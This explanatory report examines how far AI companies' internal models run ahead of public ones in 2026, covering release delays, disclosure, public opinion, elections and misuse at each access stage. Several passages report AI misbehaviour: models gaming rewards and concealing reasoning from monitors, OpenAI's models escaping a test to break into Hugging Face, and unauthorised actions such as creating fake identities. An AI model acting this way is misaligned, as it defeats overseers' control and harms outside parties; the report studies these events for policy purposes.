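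The public got a close equivalent, Fable 5, on 9 June, 105 days after Anthropic's employees got Mythos Preview. Three days later, US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw it, and the company restored access on 1 July, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). So on 24 June, four months after internal use began, the public had no model of this class.

Model 2 is harder to date. Anthropic disclosed it on 14 August in a risk report covering events up to 15 July, so employees were presumably using it by then. The company has not announced a public version. Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 depends on the test. It was 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about a month of progress, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored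 50.3%.

Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and didn't try to give it many of the general skills that the index measures. If so, its overall lead was small but its lead in AI research was large, which matters most to people worried about a takeoff inside one company. However, the older Mythos Preview scored 54.8% on the same test, higher than its successor's score, so a difference of a few points may not mean much.

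Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. It described their cyber capabilities as the strongest "of any model we have released", which leaves open whether they had caught up with Model 2.

OpenAI's Astra reached the public faster. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, then concluded on 1 September that the model met the critical threshold. Two days later it gave access to selected organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Subscribers on the $100 and $200 plans got access the next day, and those on the $20 plan a few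 hours after that, according to 9to5Mac's *GPT-6*.

OpenAI released Astra to ordinary subscribers 28 days after its first warning. It is unclear how long employees had already been using the model, because the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes its internal deployment without giving a start date.

OpenAI's employees, like the public, had to wait for Astra. The company paused reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, for two weeks on its latest models, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives 28 August as the date the large run restarted. OpenAI also restricted internal use for a period before most staff could use Astra models as coding agents. A safety delay like this need not widen the gap between internal and public models, because it delays access for both employees and the public.

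### The debate over keeping models internal

On 24 November, Axios reported that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. They worried that reinforcement learning teaches models to game their rewards, and that the most advanced systems increasingly conceal their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Some employees wanted to stop training new models altogether, while others thought these problems were fixable, according to Daily Sabah's summary of the report.

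Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might "slow down or hold back even when ...", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. Business Today reported that Anthropic had already delayed pretraining for a recent model to strengthen security.

The same report described the unreleased models as far more capable than the public ones. This is useful evidence because employees have used models that outsiders haven't seen. But the sources were anonymous, the accounts of the report give no scores, and the people most alarmed may also be the most willing to talk to a journalist. The unreleased models' mathematical results, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, make a large lead more believable. Measuring that lead would require giving a public model the same problems and the same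 amount of computing.

Nor had either company decided to stop releasing models. Anthropic had put Fable 5.2 on sale two weeks before the report.

### Why companies hold models back

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic noted in the system card that its formal safety policy did not require this. The company then needed time to build safeguards for a public version. In the month before Fable 5 came out, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on these safeguards.

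Computing power is another constraint. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to InfoQ (2026). When the model returned in July, most subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it for the first week and then had to buy credits. A shortage of chips could explain these terms, but so could a decision to charge what customers will pay.

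Safety measures also use chips. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it monitors. At that rate, chips that could handle 120 unmonitored tasks can handle only 100 monitored ones.

Fear of rivals has also led Anthropic to restrict some uses of Fable 5. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, detect requests that could help with distillation (training another model on Claude's answers) or with building frontier models, such as setting up pretraining or designing AI chips. An older Opus model then answers instead, as with cybersecurity requests. Anthropic said it did not want to speed up developers with weaker safeguards, though the classifiers also protect its business. It expected them to leave most AI research unaffected.

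An outside developer can therefore buy Fable 5 but can't use its full abilities to build a competing frontier model, while Anthropic's employees use the unrestricted version for that kind of work. The number of days until release doesn't measure this part of the gap, which is the part most relevant to whether AI research could advance very quickly inside one company.

Governments can lengthen delays too, as with the suspension of Fable 5. The White House also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

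### Why they release them anyway

A company that holds back a model loses sales and may not stay ahead for long. In April, Graham expected other companies to match Mythos Preview within six to 18 months. OpenAI released Astra after five months and claimed it surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Anthropic, Google and Meta announced updates to their leading models the same week.

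Competition also discourages companies from slowing their internal work. In February, Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while careless ones carried on.

Investors generally want releases too. Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist, told Axios that government control over release dates was "hugely bearish", because delays to a company's most valuable products could lower its valuation. Some of Anthropic's investors wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to tone down his warnings about AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*.

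A company can also narrow the gap by loosening the safeguards on a model it already sells. Customers had complained that Fable 5 refused too many legitimate requests. Anthropic said the safeguards in Fable 5.1 would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, and that some users would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interruptions. The complaints alone would have been enough reason for the change, though Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* connected it to the company's plans to sell shares.

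Employees can push in the other direction. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company had not paused some of its work in August. Researchers are scarce, so losing them might hurt a company more than a month's delay would. Still, the pressure to release has been strong enough that no leading company is known to have kept its main line of models internal for long.

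### Calendar lag and capability lag

As the *AI 2027* scenario illustrates, the same delay leaves the public further behind when research moves faster:

capability lag = length of the delay × speed of research

The lag here is in months of ordinary progress, meaning progress at the old speed.

| Delay | Ordinary pace | Twice the pace | Three times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 days (Astra, first warning to subscribers) | 0.9 months | 1.8 months | 2.8 months | 9.2 months |
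| 105 days (Mythos Preview to Fable 5) | 3.4 months | 6.9 months | 10.3 months | 34 months |
| Four months | 4 months | 8 months | 12 months | 40 months |

For 2026, the most realistic column is "twice the pace", or slightly below it. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR later estimated that the company's pace of progress had roughly doubled. Even at double speed, the 105 days before Fable 5 equal about seven months of ordinary progress, only slightly more than the six months for which OpenAI held GPT-4.

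If research speeds up during the delay, the gap depends on the average speed. For example, if research accelerates steadily from two to four times the ordinary pace over a four-month delay, it averages three times that pace, so the public ends up behind by 12 months of ordinary-pace progress.

By the same formula, a company whose research moves at ten times the ordinary pace would have to release each model within about 12 days to keep the public no more than four months of ordinary progress behind. OpenAI needed 28 days after the first warning to release Astra to subscribers. Unless testing speeds up as much as research does, the gap will widen even if no company decides to withhold a model. OpenAI expects AI to do most of its security work soon, which could shorten the checks, but only if staff can trust the models that run them.

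This calculation is rough because it treats progress as continuous. A company may need months to turn several good ideas into a new model, so the real gap grows in jumps.

### What outsiders can't see

It isn't obvious which date to measure the delay from. The 105 days are counted from the first early version of Mythos Preview, but Fable 5 has the same parameters as Mythos 5, a later model. If employees got Mythos 5 in May, for example, the public waited only a few weeks for that model. A researcher could therefore make the delay look long or short by choosing the starting date.

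The safeguards make it hard to describe the gap with a single number. On 9 June, the public had a model roughly as good as Mythos 5 at most tasks, but cybersecurity requests went to Opus 4.8, which was far worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting software flaws. The gap was therefore large for a security researcher outside the group of trusted partners, although it was close to zero for an accountant.

Some internal models are experimental. Anthropic's August report also described "Model 1", which was broadly similar to Mythos and which the company did not expect to deploy widely even internally. OpenAI had an unreleased model that it has not named. The public learned of it because of an accident in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI has since deactivated the unnamed model, according to Fortune.

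Counting experimental models can make the gap look larger than it is. If a company has ten experimental versions and compares the best score from any of them on each test with its one public model's score, the internal scores will tend to be higher even if no single version is much better overall. But leaving out all experimental models would exclude Model 2, which employees used heavily.

Most of the evidence comes late and from the companies themselves. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The most capable model in its February report was Opus 4.6, although employees began using Mythos Preview that month. An internal model could come into use and become obsolete between two reports.

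Reviewers invited by a company can see more than the public can. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic let the reviewers read five passages it had redacted from the public report and answered more than two dozen of their questions.

Even the companies are finding their models harder to compare. According to Axios, Anthropic wrote in August that its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements. If two models both get nearly full marks on a test, their scores will be almost the same even if one model is much more capable.

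### Whether the gap is growing

The length of the gap shows no clear trend. OpenAI kept GPT-4 internal for six months before releasing it in 2023, and in 2025 it planned to hold back its mathematics model for months. In 2026, the public waited three and a half months for a Mythos-class model. Model 2 may never be released, but a later public model could match it, or may already have.

The capability gap has probably grown since Murati spoke in mid-2024. Research has sped up, Anthropic has used at least one stronger model that it didn't intend to sell, and employees of both leading companies reportedly describe a large difference between internal and public models. But mid-2024 is a low baseline, because OpenAI had little unreleased capability at the time. It is much less certain that the gap is larger than it was just before GPT-4 came out, when the public had only GPT-3.5.

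Companies could settle this by publishing the date each model entered widespread internal use, along with its scores and those of the best public model on the same tests, run on the same day. The tests would need to include AI research and be hard enough to distinguish the two models. Companies would also need to test the public model with its safeguards on, since that is the version people can use. Disclosure could apply to any model used for a substantial share of the company's work, which would exclude dead ends but still include Model 2.

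The gap between a company's internal and public models is usually widest just before a release and narrowest just after, so the fairest way to track it is to compare its size just before each release. If that size rose over four or five releases, the gap would be growing, even if it nearly closed after each one.

Maheshwari and colleagues propose that a developer write a risk report whenever it deploys a substantially more capable model internally. Under that rule, Anthropic would have written one about Mythos Preview in February instead of April. Companies might object that publishing an unreleased model's scores would show rivals how well their methods work. They could avoid much of this problem by publishing only the difference between the internal and public models' scores and letting an outside tester confirm it.

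## Whether the public notices and presses for rules

Most people will never read a company's risk report, so they have little idea how far ahead of its public models its internal ones are. Some people who expect AI to transform research before anything else conclude that rules will come too late. They reason that the public judges AI by the products it uses and doesn't worry about progress it can't see, and that politicians do little about problems that don't worry voters.

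A person harmed by AI has to pass through several steps before joining a campaign for rules. Suppose AI helps a government office reject someone's claim for benefits. The claimant has to know that such offices use AI (awareness) and have a roughly correct idea of what it can do (accuracy of belief). The claimant also has to blame the AI for the refusal, rather than the clerk or the budget (attribution of harm), and care enough to vote or act differently because of it (salience). Finally, some group has to turn many such complaints into a demand for a particular rule (organised demand). Secrecy could interfere with any of these steps.

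### What people know

In a British survey of 3,513 adults, 61% had heard of large language models and 40% had used one, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025). Only 18% knew that AI could be used to assess claims for welfare benefits. In Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?*, study co-author Roshni Modhvadia called this use "really impactful". The survey suggests that most people don't notice back-office uses of AI, even when their income may depend on them.

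But 93% had heard of driverless cars, which very few of them can have used. Awareness therefore seems to depend more on publicity than on use, and an unreleased model can get publicity too.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 U.S. adults in February. In it, 48% said they had heard a lot about AI, up from 26% in December 2022. When asked for the first kind of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots, 8% named robots or science fiction, and fewer than one in 200 named AI agents, which do much of the coding inside AI companies. Most people evidently don't picture AI as a worker, though they may know about agents without thinking of them first.

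People's expectations of AI go well beyond their own experience of it. In an early March poll reported in Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, 87% of voters expected AI to change the way people live a lot or somewhat in the next few years, while 53% found it not very useful or not at all useful in their own daily lives. At least 40% of voters must therefore have given both answers (87 + 53 − 100), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people judge AI only by the products they use.

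Seeing more of AI does not necessarily make people more worried about it. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared the views of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024. Among the public, 51% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 15% of the experts. Similarly, 64% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 39% of the experts. But nearly equal shares of the public (58%) and the experts (56%) worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI.

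The experts were chosen for having written papers or given talks for AI conferences, not for having used unreleased models. Of these experts, 76% expected to benefit personally from AI, compared with 24% of the public. Employees of the leading companies, who do use unreleased models, sounded much more worried by 2026.

### Whether hidden progress keeps concern low

The Pew Research Center has asked every year since 2021 whether people are more concerned or more excited about AI. According to its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, the share of respondents who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

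The timing of the increase gives some support to the argument about secrecy. Concern rose between the surveys of mid-December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out, and August 2023 (Pew Research Center, 2026). Years of progress in laboratories had not worried people as much as a product that anyone could try. But concern then stayed flat for three years while the products became far better, so people can't simply be responding to how capable public models are.

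The latest survey is also a rough test of whether withholding a model alarms the public. It ran from 22 to 28 June 2026, eleven weeks after Anthropic announced that it would withhold Mythos Preview and while US export controls were keeping Fable 5 off the market. Concern was only two points higher than a year earlier, which could be due to chance. However, the question was about the use of AI in daily life, so people who feared only secret models might not have answered differently.

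Young adults are the exception to the flat trend. Among those under 30, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. Younger adults are also the heaviest users of chatbots, so worry about jobs is a more likely explanation than unfamiliarity. The share of adults under 30 who thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, compared with a rise from 64% to 71% among all adults.

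Most Americans expect job losses, but far fewer expect to lose their own jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, though that is up seven points from a year before.

Opinion about the speed of AI hardly changed during 2026 either. In February, 63% told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly. In October, 64% told the Associated Press and the research centre NORC that it was developing too fast (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). The polls worded the question differently, which could hide a small change, but the events of that spring and summer don't seem to have caused a large one.

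Support for rules is already high. About eight in ten Americans in the October poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Two thirds of people in Britain want AI companies closely regulated even if that slows development, according to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*. If secrecy delays regulation, it isn't because most people are content with AI as it is.

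Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI well. These doubts partly reflect who is in power. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share with little or no confidence fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose by 20 points to 74% among Democrats.

### How much AI matters to voters

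People can support rules without basing their vote on them. Before the November midterm elections, 44% of voters said AI was very important to their vote, according to Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026). But AI ranked eleventh out of 16 issues, and the average voter called about eight of the 16 very important, based on the sum of the percentages.

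Polls taken around election day seem to contradict each other on how much AI mattered to voters. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said only 1% of voters named AI as what drove their vote (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But in an NBC exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor (cited in International Business Times Australia, *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*).

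| Poll | What voters said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cygnal, after the election | AI was what drove their vote | 1% |
| Pew, before the election | AI was very important to their vote | 44% |
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor | 56% |

All three figures can be right, because AI seems to be an issue that many voters care about but few put first. Someone worried about rents, hospitals and AI can call each a major factor, but must choose one when a pollster asks which decided their vote. The NBC question also included data centres, which many people dislike for reasons that have little to do with AI's capabilities.

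One reason may be that voters couldn't tell which party to choose. In the October poll, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI. An issue can change votes only if people think the candidates would handle it differently, and many candidates had made their positions on data centres clear.

### How people learn about unreleased models

Outsiders can learn about an unreleased model through company announcements, published results, incidents, leaks, staff protests and filings for investors. Companies control some of these much more than others. For example, they decide when to announce a model or publish its proofs, but not when information leaks.

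These routes also reach different audiences. Anyone could read OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts, but few people outside mathematics could tell how large an advance they represented. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November, so it must now disclose serious business risks to investors. Investors may learn from these filings that safety problems could delay a product, but not what an unreleased model can do.

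The public learned of Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview through both a leak and an announcement. Whether the news changed many minds is hard to tell, because Fox polled voters about five weeks before the announcement and again ten days after it, but the published results cover different questions. In the second poll, reported in Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, 54% had an unfavourable view of AI. The largest majorities said it hurt privacy (63%) and job creation (56%), neither of which has much to do with Mythos's ability to find software flaws.

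Officials had more reason to respond, because the model could find flaws in software that governments use. Two months later, President Trump signed the executive order that encouraged developers to give the government early access to new models. The order concerns models that haven't been released, so Mythos is a more likely cause than chatbots or job fears, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

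In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, and an internal model was clearly responsible. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", and the disclosure led to new demands for restrictions on AI, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. OpenAI could hardly have kept the incident secret, since the victim was another company.

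Axios noted in August that Anthropic and Meta had reported similar escapes during their own tests. When an escape harms nobody outside the company, the public usually has to rely on the company to report it, though outside testers can sometimes provide evidence too. Britain's AI Security Institute documented 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake identities online.

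### The petition and the declaration

Days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of nearly a dozen AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition with 1,171 signatures. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". As Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories wanted the means to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown. This made it easier for people with different views of the danger to sign.

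The petition is the best example of internal progress leading to a public demand for rules. It is about the automation of AI research, which customers don't see, and warns that AI could advance faster than people can understand or control. The break-in publicized the petition and may have won it signatures, but probably didn't prompt it, because Bloomberg had already reported that employees were circulating the text.

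Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Anthropic publicly supported it, so calling it a staff protest would be misleading. Amodei and the others were asking for a mechanism that could slow their own main business, and each company had reason to fear slowing down alone. A sceptic could say that the leading companies were asking for rules that would also hold back their competitors, and their motives may well have been mixed.

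On 11 September, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a protest about a different issue, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems but argued that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks, because solving a problem is only a proxy for understanding it.

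The medallists were reacting to what AI companies had achieved and how they presented it. Neither public use of chatbots nor fear of unemployment appears to have been the main reason for the declaration. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts can't have been the cause, since they came out almost four weeks later. It is harder to tell how much of the medallists' concern came from released models and how much from unreleased ones. They were defending the purpose of their subject, so the declaration is weak evidence of demand for safety rules.

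### The response in Washington

On 14 September, Trump called fears that AI might destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On 4 October he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he told Reuters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China.

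Public opinion is one possible cause of this change. In the October poll, 67% of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and an election was weeks away. Another possible cause is unreleased models, some of which government testers had access to. The choice of an intelligence chief to lead the task force suggests more concern about national security than about jobs.

Trump's next remarks count somewhat against the electoral explanation. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November, about two weeks after his party's heavy defeat, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". If voters had changed his mind, the defeat might have moved him further towards regulation. But he may have been tailoring his remarks to foreign leaders. His reasons remain unclear, and his shift was smaller than the contrast between "hoax"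 and "guardrails" suggests.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, CBS News reported. Later that month, it also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios.

This investigation seems to have had more than one cause. Privacy policies concern people who use public products, while some of the best-known safety incidents of 2026 involved internal models. The investigation and the controversy over Hugging Face both began in the summer, but the timing doesn't show that the break-in prompted the investigation. Job fears probably had little to do with it, since the commission was looking for unfair or deceptive business practices.

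### Data centres and the midterms

The clearest public pressure was against data centres. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests over data centres on 3 November, Mills reported. Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on advertisements about data centres during the general election, nearly all of them negative.

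The local victories look less sweeping in detail. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* notes that 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio and that they ranged from bans to rules about zoning and approval. Towns that hold such votes are also likely to be those where a data centre is already controversial. But opposition was common elsewhere too. In a Gallup poll published in May (Jones 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*), seven in ten Americans opposed having a data centre built nearby, with 48% of all Americans strongly opposed.

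Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate, but data centres contributed little to that result. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* found that most Republicans also opposed having one in their area, but still voted predominantly for Republican candidates. The economy mattered far more to both parties' voters.

Residents who opposed data centres complained of noise, falling property values and heavy use of water and electricity, according to PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* links the opposition to the cost of living, because many people blame data centres for higher electricity bills, and to fears about jobs and the loss of human control. CBS found that people who thought AI did more harm than good were more likely to oppose data centres, but it isn't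 clear whether their dislike of AI led to their opposition or the other way round.

A pollster could separate these causes by describing the same building, with the same noise and power demand, to two groups of residents and telling only one group that it would run AI. If both groups objected equally, their objections would have little to do with AI itself.

Unreleased models can have contributed to residents' complaints only indirectly, by adding to the demand for data centres. Residents would have the same complaints about a data centre used only to answer questions from the public. Still, a company that keeps a model secret can't easily hide the buildings where it trains the model, and people can organise against those buildings without knowing what is inside.

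Pressure of this kind could slow internal research without any rule about AI models. Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans might affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. A company short of computing power might then keep more of it for research and serve fewer customers, which would widen the gap between internal and public use. It might instead build abroad. Google has announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia.

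Some of the organised demand for rules on AI itself came from within the industry. Anthropic gave at least $20 million to Public First, a political group that wants more regulation. Public First's main opponent, Leading the Future, began with more than $100 million and lost the only competitive race it entered. Anthropic knows what its internal models can do, and its donation allowed that knowledge to influence politics without depending on voters, though the company also has a commercial interest in the rules.

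### Whether secrecy delays rules or raises the alarm

The events of 2026 partly support both conclusions. Concern about AI rose sharply when people could try ChatGPT but hardly changed when Anthropic withheld Mythos. The campaigns that attracted most voters were about data centres, which people can see. If voters organise mainly against what they can see, secrecy will protect internal models from much of the public pressure.

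Withholding a model can still alarm the people best placed to do something about it. Most of the year's demands and measures aimed specifically at advanced models came from people who knew about unreleased ones. Employees published their petition without waiting for voters to ask for it, and the government sought early access to models the public had never used.

Much therefore depends on whether the company admits that it is withholding a model. When Anthropic said that Mythos was too dangerous to release, it gave officials a reason to act. A company that quietly kept a similar model for its own research would give them no such reason, and would probably delay official attention and public pressure. Even when a company announces a danger, the government may take only weak measures if voters don't insist on more, and its early-access arrangements were still voluntary in the autumn.

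Erdil and Barnett expected public opinion to shift profoundly before AI's largest effects arrived. Most Americans already wanted AI kept under human control in 2026, before any clear wave of job losses. The importance they attach to the issue could still change, and losing work to AI seems more likely to change it than reading about a model they can't use.

Better polling could show how much secrecy matters. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview nine weeks before it released Fable 5. A monthly poll, unlike an annual one, could have measured the effects of the announcement and the release separately if it had used the same questions each time and asked whether people had heard of each model.

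An experiment would give stronger evidence. Researchers could tell half of a random sample that AI companies use stronger models than they sell, then ask everyone which rules they support and where AI ranks among their concerns. With about 2,500 people in each half, they would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of four percentage points. If the information raised support for rules but AI still ranked just as low among people's concerns, secrecy would not be the main obstacle to voter pressure.

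Researchers could also compare the dates of hearings, bills and subpoenas with the dates of releases, leaks and incidents, and look at the reasons officials gave at the time. Undisclosed models would be the hardest to study, because nobody outside the company could measure the delay until a leak or later disclosure revealed when employees had begun using them.

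## When misuse becomes possible, and for whom

People can misuse a model even while only its developer has it. An employee might use it to commit crimes, or a thief might copy it. Each time the company widens access, more people are able to misuse the model. Secrecy limits that number, but it also keeps the people who will have to defend against misuse from knowing what to prepare for.

### Who can misuse a model at each stage

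During internal deployment, the danger comes from the company's staff and from anyone who breaks into its computers. Few people have access, but some of them may be using a version without safeguards. If someone stole a copy of the model's parameters, the company couldn't monitor that copy or switch it off. Steven Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, noted in *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?* (2025) that Anthropic's security measures for Claude Opus 4 aimed to keep out many attackers but not all.

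A thief may not need the model, because a discovery that staff make with it may fit on a few pages, which are much easier to smuggle out than the model's parameters. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raised this possibility for encryption-breaking methods that AI companies discover.

Insiders can also gain power without stealing anything. According to Defense One (2026), a US directive issued in June 2026 told intelligence and defence agencies to give their staff the most advanced models without delay, and encouraged the agencies to buy from several suppliers. Buying from several suppliers would reduce the dependence on one company that Stix and colleagues worried about, but it wouldn't stop a government from using a model against its own citizens before they knew the model existed.

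Limited external access adds partners' employees, and anyone who breaks into partners' systems, to the people who could misuse the model. Anthropic has offered access to about 200 organisations through Project Glasswing. If each independently had a 1% chance per year of letting an attacker in, the chance of at least one break-in per year would be 87% (1 − 0.99^200). At 0.1% each, it would be 18%. But a partner normally gets an account, not a copy of the model, so the developer can close the account once it notices the break-in.

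Once a model is deployed publicly, anyone who can defeat its safeguards can also misuse it. If the safeguards stop 99% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A watchful company might suspend the account well before the hundredth attempt.

When a model's weights are released openly, everyone else can use it too, including people whom every company has banned. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but never worked against safeguarded Claude models. More sophisticated techniques might have done better against Claude. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai.

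Wider access also helps defenders. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Defenders that no AI company has chosen as a partner may not have access to a better model.

### The adaptation buffer

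Because capabilities spread gradually, anyone who learns of one early has time to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this time an adaptation buffer. It starts when people learn that a dangerous capability is coming and ends when it becomes widely available.

Toner bases her argument on a distinction between two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is whichever models are the most capable at the time. Training them takes more and more computing power, so a government can track them by watching a few enormous data centres. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. The cost of reproducing that ability falls over time, so more and more people can afford it.

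If algorithms improve threefold each year, as Stix and colleagues assumed, a capability that first cost $100 million to train would cost about $11 million after two years and $400,000 after five, even if chips got no cheaper. A government that began by watching a few companies would later have to watch thousands of firms and hobbyists. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could start with enrichment plants but would eventually have to investigate anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

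Using a given capability also gets cheaper. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute compared Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later. On cybersecurity tasks that both models solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek $0.28, at advertised prices.

Better forecasts and tests can lengthen the buffer by letting people start preparing sooner, and delaying the release of open weights can give them more time to finish. Toner supports both measures, but warns that the buffer could still be too short if several dangers arrived within a few years, or if somebody found a technique that made already downloaded models much better at hacking. She also doubts that adapting over time would work against AI that escapes human control.

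### Lasting nonproliferation or resilience

Toner was responding to Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They want to keep dangerous models away from malicious people indefinitely. By Toner's account, they propose that governments track advanced chips, companies secure the parameters of models that people could misuse, and developers build in safeguards against helping attackers.

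Toner accepts most of the reasoning behind this plan. She agrees that AI could make terrible attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that a single success might kill millions. If an open-weight model gave each of 1,000 would-be attackers a one in 10,000 chance of starting a pandemic, there would be an almost 10% chance that at least one succeeded. Resilience might save many lives after such an attack but couldn't undo it.

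In their follow-up essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor object that permanent restrictions would require ever greater government powers. Nuclear controls took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation. They were enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium, and AI has no equally effective bottleneck. Chip controls can limit who trains the largest models, but as Toner points out, they can't stop someone from running a model on eight chips in a basement. Governments would have to restrict open-weight models, and perhaps what researchers can publish. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that the United States once put export controls on encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and officials later reversed those policies, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

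They would rather put the effort into resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks, whoever carries them out. Governments and companies could pay people to report software flaws, use AI to test the defences of schools and hospitals, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. Free tools have found flaws faster than humans for years, and they have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems.

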